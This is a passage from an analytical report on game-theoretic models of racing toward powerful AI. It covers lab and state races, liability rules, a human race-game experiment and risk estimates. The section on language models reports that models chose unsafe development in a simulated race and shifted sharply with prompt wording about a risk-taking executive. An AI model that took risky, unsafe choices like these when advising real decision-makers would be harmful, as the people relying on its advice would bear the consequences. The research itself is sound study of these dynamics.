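Gan assumed the 50% share, an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% chance of disaster, then chose the contest strength that would make 50% an equilibrium, so the model does not predict that labs race at that speed. This fitting is also part of the reason the contest matters so much in the model. Discounting and the externality explain 0.75% of an 8.25% hurdle, and the contest has to explain the rest. If the contest were half as strong, the labs would spend 8% on research and the chance of disaster would be 49%. If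 it were twice as strong, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81%. The direction of these effects is more reliable than any of the figures.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of disaster at full speed, again calibrating the contest so that labs spend 50% on research.

| | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle | 8.25% | 1.7% |
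| Chance of disaster under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's part of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average over the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At 25%, the externality accounts on average for more of the gap than the contest does. But the labs in the second column are also in a much weaker contest. A month of delay is worth less when there is less danger, so a weak contest is enough to keep them at 50%. Based on the hurdle figures, a one-year lead in this weaker contest multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12, instead of 2.5.

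The fit is impossible below about 11.8%. A month of delay at the 50% share is then worth less than 0.75%, so discounting and the externality alone push the labs past 50%, even without a contest. The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Both are limits on reproducing the assumed speed and don't measure how much danger would make a lab hold back.

### How labs respond to greater danger

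Isolating the effect of fear requires keeping the contest the same while changing the danger. In the model, the value of a month at any given research share is proportional to the cumulative hazard at full speed, so the paper's results for other contests and numbers of labs also give the share that three labs would choose at different levels of danger. The last column assumes that the labs' fear is accurate.

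| Feared chance of disaster at a 50% research share | Share the labs choose | Chance of disaster in the resulting race |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 29% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 81% | 25% | 73% |
| 90% | 11% | 71% |
| 98% | 3.1% | 70% |

Above 75%, greater danger slows the labs considerably but hardly makes the race safer. Each lab slows only until another month of delay is no longer worth what the lab itself loses by waiting, which leaves most of the added danger in place. No level of fear makes the common rule's pace an equilibrium, because at that pace another month is worth only 0.25%, and a racing lab won't wait for less than 8.25%. More danger slows both the race and the common rule, but it does not close the gap between these thresholds.

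Counting a larger loss works better. A lab in the model loses only its own business in a disaster. If labs treated the disaster as three times as bad as losing their own business, their hurdle would fall by two thirds, to 2.75%, and the race would slow to the pace in the second row of the first table, with a 33% chance of disaster. A lab would use a factor of three if it gave its two rivals' losses the same weight as its own. At a factor of 11, the chance of disaster would be 12%. At a factor of 33, the labs would choose the common rule's pace without any rule.

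People who expect a disaster to kill them and their families could easily think it 33 times as bad as bankruptcy. A lab run for its shareholders' profits would not. (A common rule that counted the same larger loss would be slower still.)

Each lab in this model chooses its research share once, so the labs cannot respond to one another during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can be an equilibrium because a rival sees any breach and responds to it. The finding here that no common pace is stable therefore applies to labs that cannot monitor each other and retaliate.

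### More labs, open publication and one lab's restraint

Adding a lab raises the racing hurdle in two ways. Each lab has a smaller share of the industry's stake in avoiding disaster, and it has one more rival to take the prize from. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0%, and they spend 11% on research. The hurdle rises to 8.25% with three labs and 10.6% with four, which drives research up to the 95% limit. The chance of disaster rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

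Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more companies meant more risk, but they divided a fixed pool of resources among the companies, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. The figures above assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its full hazard instead, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

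Open publication has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would share one frontier and none could get ahead. This would also remove the externality, because a lab's research would bring forward every lab's arrival by the same amount as its own, and the benefit of speed would be shared across the industry just as the danger is. Each lab would then weigh the benefit against the danger as the common rule does, and the average research share would fall to 0.06%.

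Labs would have to publish everything immediately for this to work. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Gan interprets the disaster as misaligned AI, so the result doesn't account for what malicious readers might do with the findings.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the labs would achieve if all three made the same cut. A smaller cut by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the joint reduction. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the chance of disaster falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

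Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. When one lab slows down, its rivals are more likely to win, which can make further speed more or less valuable to them. If N labs start level, rivals respond to a small cut in one lab's speed by slowing down too when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one lab's business. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times that business, and in the main example it is worth exactly three times. With two labs, any prize is enough. Unilateral restraint is therefore more likely to spread between two rivals than among a larger group.

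Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it does not limit speed, so each lab's hurdle does not change. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce it to 4.1%. This is another case of risk compensation, though here the extra capability research offsets only part of the benefit.

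### The suicide region

Gan's labs count only their own loss. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which even that loss has no effect on the decision. The model comes from real options theory, which studies when to make an uncertain, irreversible investment. Uncertainty is normally a reason to wait, but Tan argues that it stops being one when the first to deploy takes the whole prize and a failure ruins everyone.

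Two states can each deploy a powerful AI, at a cost I. The first to do so wins a prize G if it keeps control, with probability 1 − p. With probability p it loses control, and both states lose D. The state that deploys first expects

(1 − p)G − pD − I,

and the state that lets its rival go first expects −pD. The difference is (1 − p)G − I, which doesn't contain D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. As in the basic game when a second builder adds no risk, holding back does not make a state any safer.

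Suppose G = 1, D = 10, I = 0.1 and the feared risk is 20%. Deploying first is worth −1.3, but letting the rival deploy is worth −2. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases like this, where deploying has a negative expected value but is still better than being second. With these payoffs, the region runs from a feared risk of about 8% to 90%. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a short version of the argument for general readers, concludes that states will race even when the chance of catastrophe is high, because they consider certain defeat worse.

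The size of the disaster cancels out when a state compares going first with going second, but its probability still matters because a state that loses control also misses the prize. In the example, once the risk exceeds 90%, the remaining chance of victory no longer covers the cost of deployment, and both states would rather go second. A larger D widens the suicide region because more deployments then carry an expected loss, but it doesn't make any of them less attractive than second place.

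The derivation of the region contains a slip. Tan's printed condition for its existence is, when the loser gets no share of the prize,

D > ((1 − p)G − I)/p.

This is the condition for a particular deployment to have a negative expected value. The region itself exists whenever D is above zero, because with any shared loss, it takes a larger prize to make deployment worthwhile than to make first place better than second. The correction makes the region easier to enter, and Tan's main argument still holds.

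Tan's ruin cost is the same as D in the basic game. L is zero in Tan's model because the state that comes second loses nothing if the winner stays in control, which is odd for a paper that describes second place as the loss of sovereignty. A positive L would make going first even more attractive.

The comparison leaves out the case in which both states wait. Mutual waiting is worth 0 in Tan's model, so a state in the suicide region that expects its rival to wait would wait too. The upper edge of the region, where the value of deployment stops being negative, is the basic game's restraint condition with the cost of deployment included. The suicide region is therefore an assurance game for states that can still choose whether to race.

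Tan replies to a similar point when discussing the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. Their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's assumes that the race is under way and the rival is accelerating. Tan's conclusion follows from that assumption, but it concerns the racing threshold. Fear of disaster could still support restraint between states that have not yet committed to deploying.

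A fuller dynamic model might support a stronger conclusion. If both states expect deployment to become worthwhile as the prize grows or the risk falls, each may want to deploy just before the other. Fear of being beaten could then move deployment earlier, step by step, into the suicide region. In Tan's model, the value of AI varies randomly over time and safety improves, but the thresholds come from comparing first and second place at a single moment. Tan leaves the best time to deploy to later research.

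#### Warning shots

In the model, states race as before after a limited AI disaster, unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. They come to believe that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels, so it doesn't affect their choice. Many people expect such a disaster to make governments more cautious, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear power. Tan's examples include an automated trader that sets off a financial crash and a system that balances an electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals.

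Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own system carries a 20% risk of disaster and its rival's a 30% risk. If the loss from disaster, D, is 10, deploying before its rival lowers the state's expected loss from 3 to 2, so it has a reason to go first even if it does not want the prize. If a warning shot raised D to 20, that reduction would double. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and it is strongest among those who fear disaster most and trust their rivals least.

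The prediction that smaller disasters fail to deter depends on each state being certain that its rival will deploy. In the basic game with L = 0, raising the feared risk from 10% to 20% cuts the trust required for restraint from 82% to 25%. A warning shot that changed both states' estimates by that much could make restraint possible between rivals that had trusted each other too little, but it would not deter a state that already thought its rival was certain to deploy.

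### The liability that would restore waiting

The loss from a disaster cancels because both states bear it. A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys does not cancel. Suppose that a regulator makes the first state pay F if its system escapes control. Going first is then better than going second only if the prize is above

(I + pF)/(1 − p).

The right size for the penalty F depends on what the regulator wants. If F = D, a state goes first only when deployment would have positive expected value for it without the penalty, which is enough to close the suicide region as Tan defines it. But such a deployment can still harm the two states as a pair, since the rival also loses D in a disaster and gains nothing from success. A planner who counted both losses would deploy only if the prize exceeded (I + 2pD)/(1 − p). Tan's "double liability rule" sets F = 2D to match that threshold.

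| Liability of the first to deploy (D = 10, I = 0.1) | Smallest prize worth racing for, 5% risk | Smallest prize worth racing for, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| 2D | 1.2 | 5.1 |

At a 5% risk and a prize of 1, deployment is a good bet for the state that deploys but a bad bet for the pair, so a liability of D would let it go ahead, while a liability of 2D would stop it.

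The algebra is correct for a winner who takes everything, but it does not fit the penalty Tan describes. Nobody could collect a fine after the end of civilisation, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The formula instead applies F only if there is a disaster. If a developer is certain to forfeit the deposit, the amount that matches the planner's threshold is 2pD. At a 20% risk, the deposit would be 4 instead of 20. It also does nothing to deter a developer that has a certificate, so its usefulness depends on how well the certifier can judge the risk.

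The rule also includes the losses of only two states. If other countries would suffer too, the liability has to cover everyone's loss, which could be far more than 2D.

Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly for severe disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit still raises the prize needed to justify rushing. Rival governments would need an authority to hold their deposits and decide when to keep them, which is much harder to arrange than giving a regulator that power over companies in one country.

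Sharing the prize would also weaken the incentive to rush, because a state would lose less by coming second. If the loser received a share S of the prize, the value of S that matches the planner's threshold would be pD/(I + 2pD), or about 49% in the example with a 20% risk. With an equal split, neither state would gain anything by going first. The required share is close to one half because deployment costs so little compared with the disaster that even a slight advantage for the winner is enough to start a rush.

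Gan's labs and Tan's states respond very differently to how bad a disaster would be, because only the labs can reduce the risk by holding back. A lab that slows down makes the industry a little safer, so it has some reason to do it. Waiting achieves nothing for a state, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway.

### Two countries without verification

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that can each pause or advance their AI programmes. If they cannot check on each other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

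Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both advance. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of disaster is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A country that advances alone therefore has an 80% chance of getting 5, minus 0.8 for advancing, which gives an expected payoff of 3.2.

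| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a joint race, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of disaster and 0.6 from saved development costs. Gan assumes the order of these payoffs and chose the numbers for illustration, so the table shows what a prisoner's dilemma would look like but is not evidence that the two countries are in one.

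Under the same formulas, the dilemma would end if the chance of disaster with one country advancing were at least 34% instead of 20%. Neither country would then gain by breaking a mutual pause, even without verification, but mutual racing would also remain an equilibrium. If one country advancing alone were as dangerous as both advancing, at 40%, a country would pause only if it were at least 67% sure that its rival would too.

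In Gan's simulations of the underlying technology, the chance of disaster if both countries advance from the start is 80%, much higher than in the table. At that risk, a joint race is worth −0.2, and a country would rather pause alone than join it, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if a lone advance still carried only a 20% risk, the game would be chicken.

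## How people and AI models play a race game

The models described so far assume that each side works out which choice benefits it most and then makes that choice. Two small studies from 2026 test that assumption in the same race game, one with people and one with AI models. Restraint in this game means choosing safe development in every round.

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished the experiment. Pairs of strangers acted as two companies racing for technological supremacy.

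In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe and then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 point each for the round if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had moved furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

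At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. A player who finished behind kept the points from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

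### Where the thresholds fall

Suppose each player chooses to be safe or unsafe at the start and keeps to that choice for nine rounds. Two safe players earn 59 points each, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 if there is no setback. The safe player in that pairing earns 5.4. Two unsafe players earn 68 each if there is no setback.

Let p be the maximum risk, which a player who always chooses Unsafe bears in full. Mutual safe play is an equilibrium when 59 is at least (1 − p) × 121.6, so the restraint threshold is 51.5%. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium while (1 − p) × 68 is at least 5.4, so the racing threshold is 92.1%. (The instructions wrongly told participants to expect ten rounds on average, but that would move the thresholds only to 51.6% and 91.4%.)

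| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% |

At a 10% risk of losing control, both players do better if they both race than if they both hold back, so there is no dilemma. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma above 13.2% and an assurance game above 51.5%. The 60% and 90% groups both played an assurance game, but at 90% players needed much less trust that the other would hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

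The first threshold fits the basic game's formula, G/(G + D). Compared with mutual safe play, winning alone without a setback gains a player 62.6 points (G), and a setback loses 59 (D). The threshold is close to one half because these two amounts are nearly equal.

The design comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which presents an evolutionary model where developers copy whichever strategies earn most. If the prize is close and cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk exceeds 33%. But imitation favours safe development only above 78%, where it becomes the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With five developers, this threshold rises to 94%. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues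 (2020) found much less unsafe development when a few developers have far more connections than the rest. Under the experiment's payoffs, safe development becomes the better choice against a rival with even odds of being safe at 66% risk, which lies between the risk levels of the two higher-risk groups.

Both thresholds hold only if players never change course. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that single choice carries a 10% risk and yields about 99 points on average, compared with 59 from staying safe.

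Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Of the four strategies, only the two that open with Unsafe are stable when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%. At 90%, only the copying strategy that opens with Safe is stable. So theory predicts the large change in behaviour between 60% and 90%.

Even that safe strategy has a weakness that the four-way comparison leaves out. The race can first end after round five. Against a rival who opens with Safe and then copies, a player who chooses Unsafe only in that round expects about 61 points at a 90% maximum risk, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Small risks were also the most tempting in the continuous moratorium game.

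### A setback for one player only

In this game, a setback harms only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control harms both sides in most of the earlier models. This difference matters much more for the second threshold than for the first.

Suppose instead that one common disaster, with the same probability p, wipes out both players' earnings whether one or both race. In this report's own calculation, the restraint threshold stays at 51.5%, because a player who breaks mutual restraint faces the same risk as before. The racing threshold disappears, because a safe player facing an unsafe one now expects (1 − p) × 5.4, which is less than the (1 − p) × 68 from racing too at any risk below certainty. Staying out of the race offers no protection, as in the basic game when a second builder adds no risk.

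The racing threshold would return to exactly 92.1% if each unsafe player ran a separate risk of destroying both players' earnings. Two unsafe players would then each expect to earn (1 − p)² × 68.

Because only the winner bears the risk, second place is also unusually attractive. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player always chooses Unsafe. A rival who opens with Safe and then copies that player stays half a step behind throughout. Over nine rounds, the follower earns a certain 16.6 points, while the winner expects only 11.8. If the winner's setback also wiped out the follower's points, the follower would expect about 1.7 and would do better to race from the start. The safe strategy is therefore stable at 90% largely because the loser escapes the winner's setback.

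Han and colleagues found that sharing the harm made little difference when the prize was close. In that version of their model, a safe developer who loses the race has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster. A country that lost a race to AI but still had a population to protect would have more to lose.

### What people chose

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The gap between the lowest-risk group and each of the other two is about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The comparison the experimenters registered in advance was between 60% and 90%, and that gap is only 0.03 of a standard deviation.

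Behaviour therefore shifted by only eight percentage points between 10% and 60%, the interval that contains the first threshold. Even that shift is uncertain, because the experimenters added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results, and South Africans made up 69% of it but only 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant. No group had a maximum risk above 92.1%, so the experiment doesn't test the second threshold.

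The most striking result is the lack of any change between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, even though required trust falls from 68% to 3% over that range. This may be partly because required trust here means confidence that a rival will never choose Unsafe, and few rivals played that way. Against someone who chooses Unsafe at random 56% of the time, a player who never chooses Unsafe expects about 7 points at a 90% maximum risk, while one who always does expects about 12. A real rival might reciprocate safe choices, but a participant who did not expect this was not foolish to race.

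The evolutionary model predicts a much sharper change. With standard settings, it predicts that 99% of choices will be unsafe at a 10% maximum risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the actual choices only with settings in which players respond weakly to payoffs and often try strategies at random. That version describes the averages, but it gives little reason to expect a sudden change at any threshold.

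Before the race, participants also chose among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a risky gamble with a higher average return. Their choices did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

### Rivals and race position

The rival's last move mattered more to participants' choices than the risk did. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A participant who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. Participants who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, although that pattern weakens once the analysis includes recent moves and race position.

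The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the participant's opening move. After participants had themselves chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations shows no clear effect of position.

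The experimenters had not planned these analyses in advance, and the findings do not establish causes. Race position also partly reflects earlier choices, since players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

A trailing player may take risks because it fears losing, but it may also do so because of the game's rules. A player too far behind to catch up earns more in every round by choosing Unsafe and will never face a setback. By contrast, the hostile laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues risks a disaster that would harm it too.

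### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against copies of itself. Five were small or fast versions, and the other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model supplied 60 players, counting both sides of every race.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The next table shows how often each of the five models with published figures chose Unsafe at each risk level, with 20 players in each cell. The row for people starts from the second round.

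| Share of unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, standard settings | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

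The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, but gradually. GPT-5-nano played cautiously even at 10% risk, where two unsafe players earn more on average than two safe ones.

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the simple theory. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk, 10%, and almost never at the highest. If it played equally often at all three levels, as the models in the table did, its overall rate of 33% implies that it hardly ever chose Unsafe at 60% either. Its behaviour would then switch between 10% and 60%, which is consistent with the 51.5% threshold. But a simple rule such as "avoid large risks" would produce the same pattern, and distinguishing the two would require runs at levels closer to the threshold, such as 45% and 55%.

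GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did overall, but it responded to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, although it played Unsafe far less often. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players carried the most weight.

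People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and all eleven appeared among the human players. Every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of just two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano players followed one of three. A simulation that used copies of one model to represent many decision-makers would therefore miss most of the variation among real ones.

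In separate races among three to five copies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. GPT-5-nano seemed to be responding to falling behind, but its pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks.

Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In contrast, the attitudes to risk that people showed before the game had almost no relation to how they played. If a government or company let an AI system advise it in a race, a few words in the instructions might matter more than the estimated danger.

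It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions that required updating the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. When they gave it the payoff arithmetic for each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%.

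The labels may also affect choices. When Pham and colleagues replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the results depended on which letter stood for which option. Models and people that choose an option called "Safe" may be responding to the word.

### What stakes of a few pounds can show

The human participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. A setback cost them a bonus of two or three pounds at most. These stakes are too small to show how a president would weigh the loss of a country. The 51.5% threshold should not be applied to AI policy either, because it comes from a game in which disaster is about as bad as victory is good. When disaster is ten times as bad as victory is good, the restraint threshold in the basic game is 9.1%.

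Experimenters could reproduce that ratio by giving players more money at the start, which they would lose in a setback. They could also make both players lose their money in a setback, which would make the game much more like a real loss of control. But they could not reproduce the size of the loss, and people may think about extinction quite differently from losing a small sum.

Governments also have months to study their options and can negotiate, whereas each participant had two minutes per move, no advisers and no way to talk to the other player. But participants saw their rival's move as soon as each round ended, which is better monitoring than any arms control treaty provides, and most of their choices were still unsafe.

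The experiment is more useful for checking the assumption that behaviour changes once risk passes a threshold. Even in a short game with stated payoffs, people reacted more to what their rival had just done than to a rise in the maximum risk from 60% to 90%. States might calculate more carefully, but they would have to estimate the risks and payoffs that participants were shown.

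## Where current risk estimates fall against the thresholds

A government that has to judge the danger for itself can use a published risk estimate to work out how bad disaster would have to be for restraint to be worthwhile. In the basic game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium at a feared risk of p if D is at least (1 − p)/p times G. The last column of the table shows how much trust restraint also requires when D = 10, G = L = 1 and a second builder adds no risk.

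| Feared risk from a lone builder | Lowest D/G for stable restraint | Required trust if D/G = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 15% | 5.7 | 57% |
| 25% | 3 | 30% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 3% |

Published estimates of AI risk cover this whole range, but none of those below measures exactly p, the chance that one side causes a disaster by building while its rival holds back.

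### What the estimates measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. Its three questions about extinction or disempowerment covered future AI in general, people failing to control advanced AI, and the next hundred years. The question about control comes closest to the danger in the race models. The median answer to it was 10% and the average was 19%, while the median for each of the other two was 5%.

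A government that gave every respondent equal weight would use the average estimate, 19%, because its expected loss is proportional to the probability of disaster. Disaster would then have to be 4.3 times as bad as victory is good. If the government used the typical respondent's estimate, 10%, that ratio would have to be nine.

Roussel and colleagues rely partly on this survey for the 15% risk in their moratorium model. That is a reasonable number to put in a model, but it doesn't come directly from either of the surveys they cite. They point out that 38% to 51% of respondents to this one saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, but that range is the share of researchers who held this view, not the probability of the outcome. In the older survey, published by Müller and Bostrom in 2016, bad and extremely bad outcomes together had a 31% chance, but a merely bad outcome could be much less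 serious than losing control.

An estimate for a century, or for all future AI, can be higher or lower than p, the risk from a single reckless project once somebody starts it. Including futures in which nobody builds a dangerous system lowers the estimate, while combining the risk from every project raises it. Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 5%. If all of it comes from one hasty project that has an even chance of going ahead, p is 10% and the required ratio is 9. If it comes from ten equally dangerous, independent projects that will certainly go ahead, p is about 0.5% and the required ratio is 194.

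The 75% chance of catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* comes from a worked example that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026. It is the group's judgement of the risk if three companies go through the 18-month takeoff period at full speed, and it covers only those 18 months. A researcher could accept it and still put the overall chance of catastrophe at 7.5% in a survey, if she thought such a takeoff had a one in ten chance of happening and saw no other danger.

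Since the 75% describes three companies racing, it is closer to q, the risk of a joint race, than to p. If each company is equally dangerous and their failures are independent, one company racing alone carries a 37% risk. For mutual restraint to be an equilibrium, disaster then has to be 1.7 times as bad as victory is good, rather than a third as bad, as it would be if p were 75%. If the companies use the same methods and their systems share the same flaw, one company racing alone could be nearly as dangerous as three.

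The example also shows that restraint may not be safe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40%. A company that broke such a rule would be adding to a danger that already existed, so only the added part can deter it. If careful development carries a risk of p₀ and a breach raises it to p₁, restraint requires

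D/G ≥ (1 − p₁)/(p₁ − p₀).

If a single breach raised the risk from 40% to 75%, the required ratio would be 0.71, about twice the figure in the table. In Gan's less alarming case, where the two risks are 10% and 25%, the required ratio would be 5 instead of 3.

### How bad a disaster would seem

Judging whether restraint is stable requires a value for D/G as well as a risk estimate, and nobody has measured D/G for any government. One way to find it would be to ask a leader for the largest chance of disaster he would accept in return for otherwise certain victory. His answer would be the restraint threshold. An answer of 1% would mean a D/G of 99, and 25% would mean a D/G of 3. But a leader would have good reason to lie, because a rival might give way to someone who seemed willing to run enormous risks.

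D is also an average over very different disasters. Suppose a government fears a 10% risk of losing control, made up of a 2% chance of extinction, which it considers 100 times as bad as victory is good, and an 8% chance of a disaster that most people survive, which it considers twice as bad. D is then 21.6, well above the 9 that restraint requires at a 10% risk. If the government ignored extinction, the risk would be 8% and D would be 2. Restraint at that risk requires 11.5, so the government would build. Almost the whole case for restraint comes from the chance of extinction, which is the less likely disaster and one that nobody has experience valuing.

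Nuclear powers accept some risk of annihilation to avoid attack or domination by a rival, which suggests that they put a finite value on survival, or at least act as if they did. Some people would say that extinction is infinitely bad, which would make the restraint threshold zero, so no state should build if there is any risk. But a state that held this view could never do anything that raised the chance of extinction by even one in a billion, however great the benefit.

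An infinite D would not always favour restraint either. A state would disregard victory and defeat and choose whatever made extinction least likely. If it expected its rival to build a system and thought its own would be slightly safer, it might race for that reason alone. Mutual restraint also leaves other threats to survival that a well-controlled AI might reduce, such as nuclear war.

For someone who cares only about people alive today, the loss from extinction is the rest of those people's lives, which is huge but finite. The loss is larger for someone who also counts future generations. A ratio of 19 seems easy to reach if victory means a lead in trade or weapons, but that is less obvious if victory means lasting safety from every rival.

 

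### What Washington and Beijing appear to fear

President Trump has publicly described the risk as low. In September 2026 he told a technology conference by telephone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He was milder in a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November, where he called the risk "not nearly as real" as people say and added that the Justice Department could manage it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). As an example, he said that officials had told the head of a big AI company to get ready to go to jail. Nobody has publicly confirmed the story, according to SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*, a Czech account of the interview. The threat of prison may deter an executive from misusing AI, but that is a different danger from a system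 escaping control, which the threat would not prevent.

The interviewer, Ross Douthat, also reminded Trump that heads of AI companies speak of a 10% chance that the technology will destroy humanity. Trump replied that China would have it anyway, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. His reply assumes that a rival is already building, so it concerns the racing threshold. If a second builder adds no risk, his reasoning is sound even if the chance of destruction is 90%. But the reply doesn't show what he would do if China held back. Neither does his remark that he doesn't mind guardrails as long as they don't leave the United States in "a deep second position", which concerns the loser's loss.

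At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called for care with AI's "bad elements" but opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). (SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI in general.) A leader who rejects even international rules, which could bind China too, probably either fears loss of control too little to want mutual restraint or doubts that China would comply.

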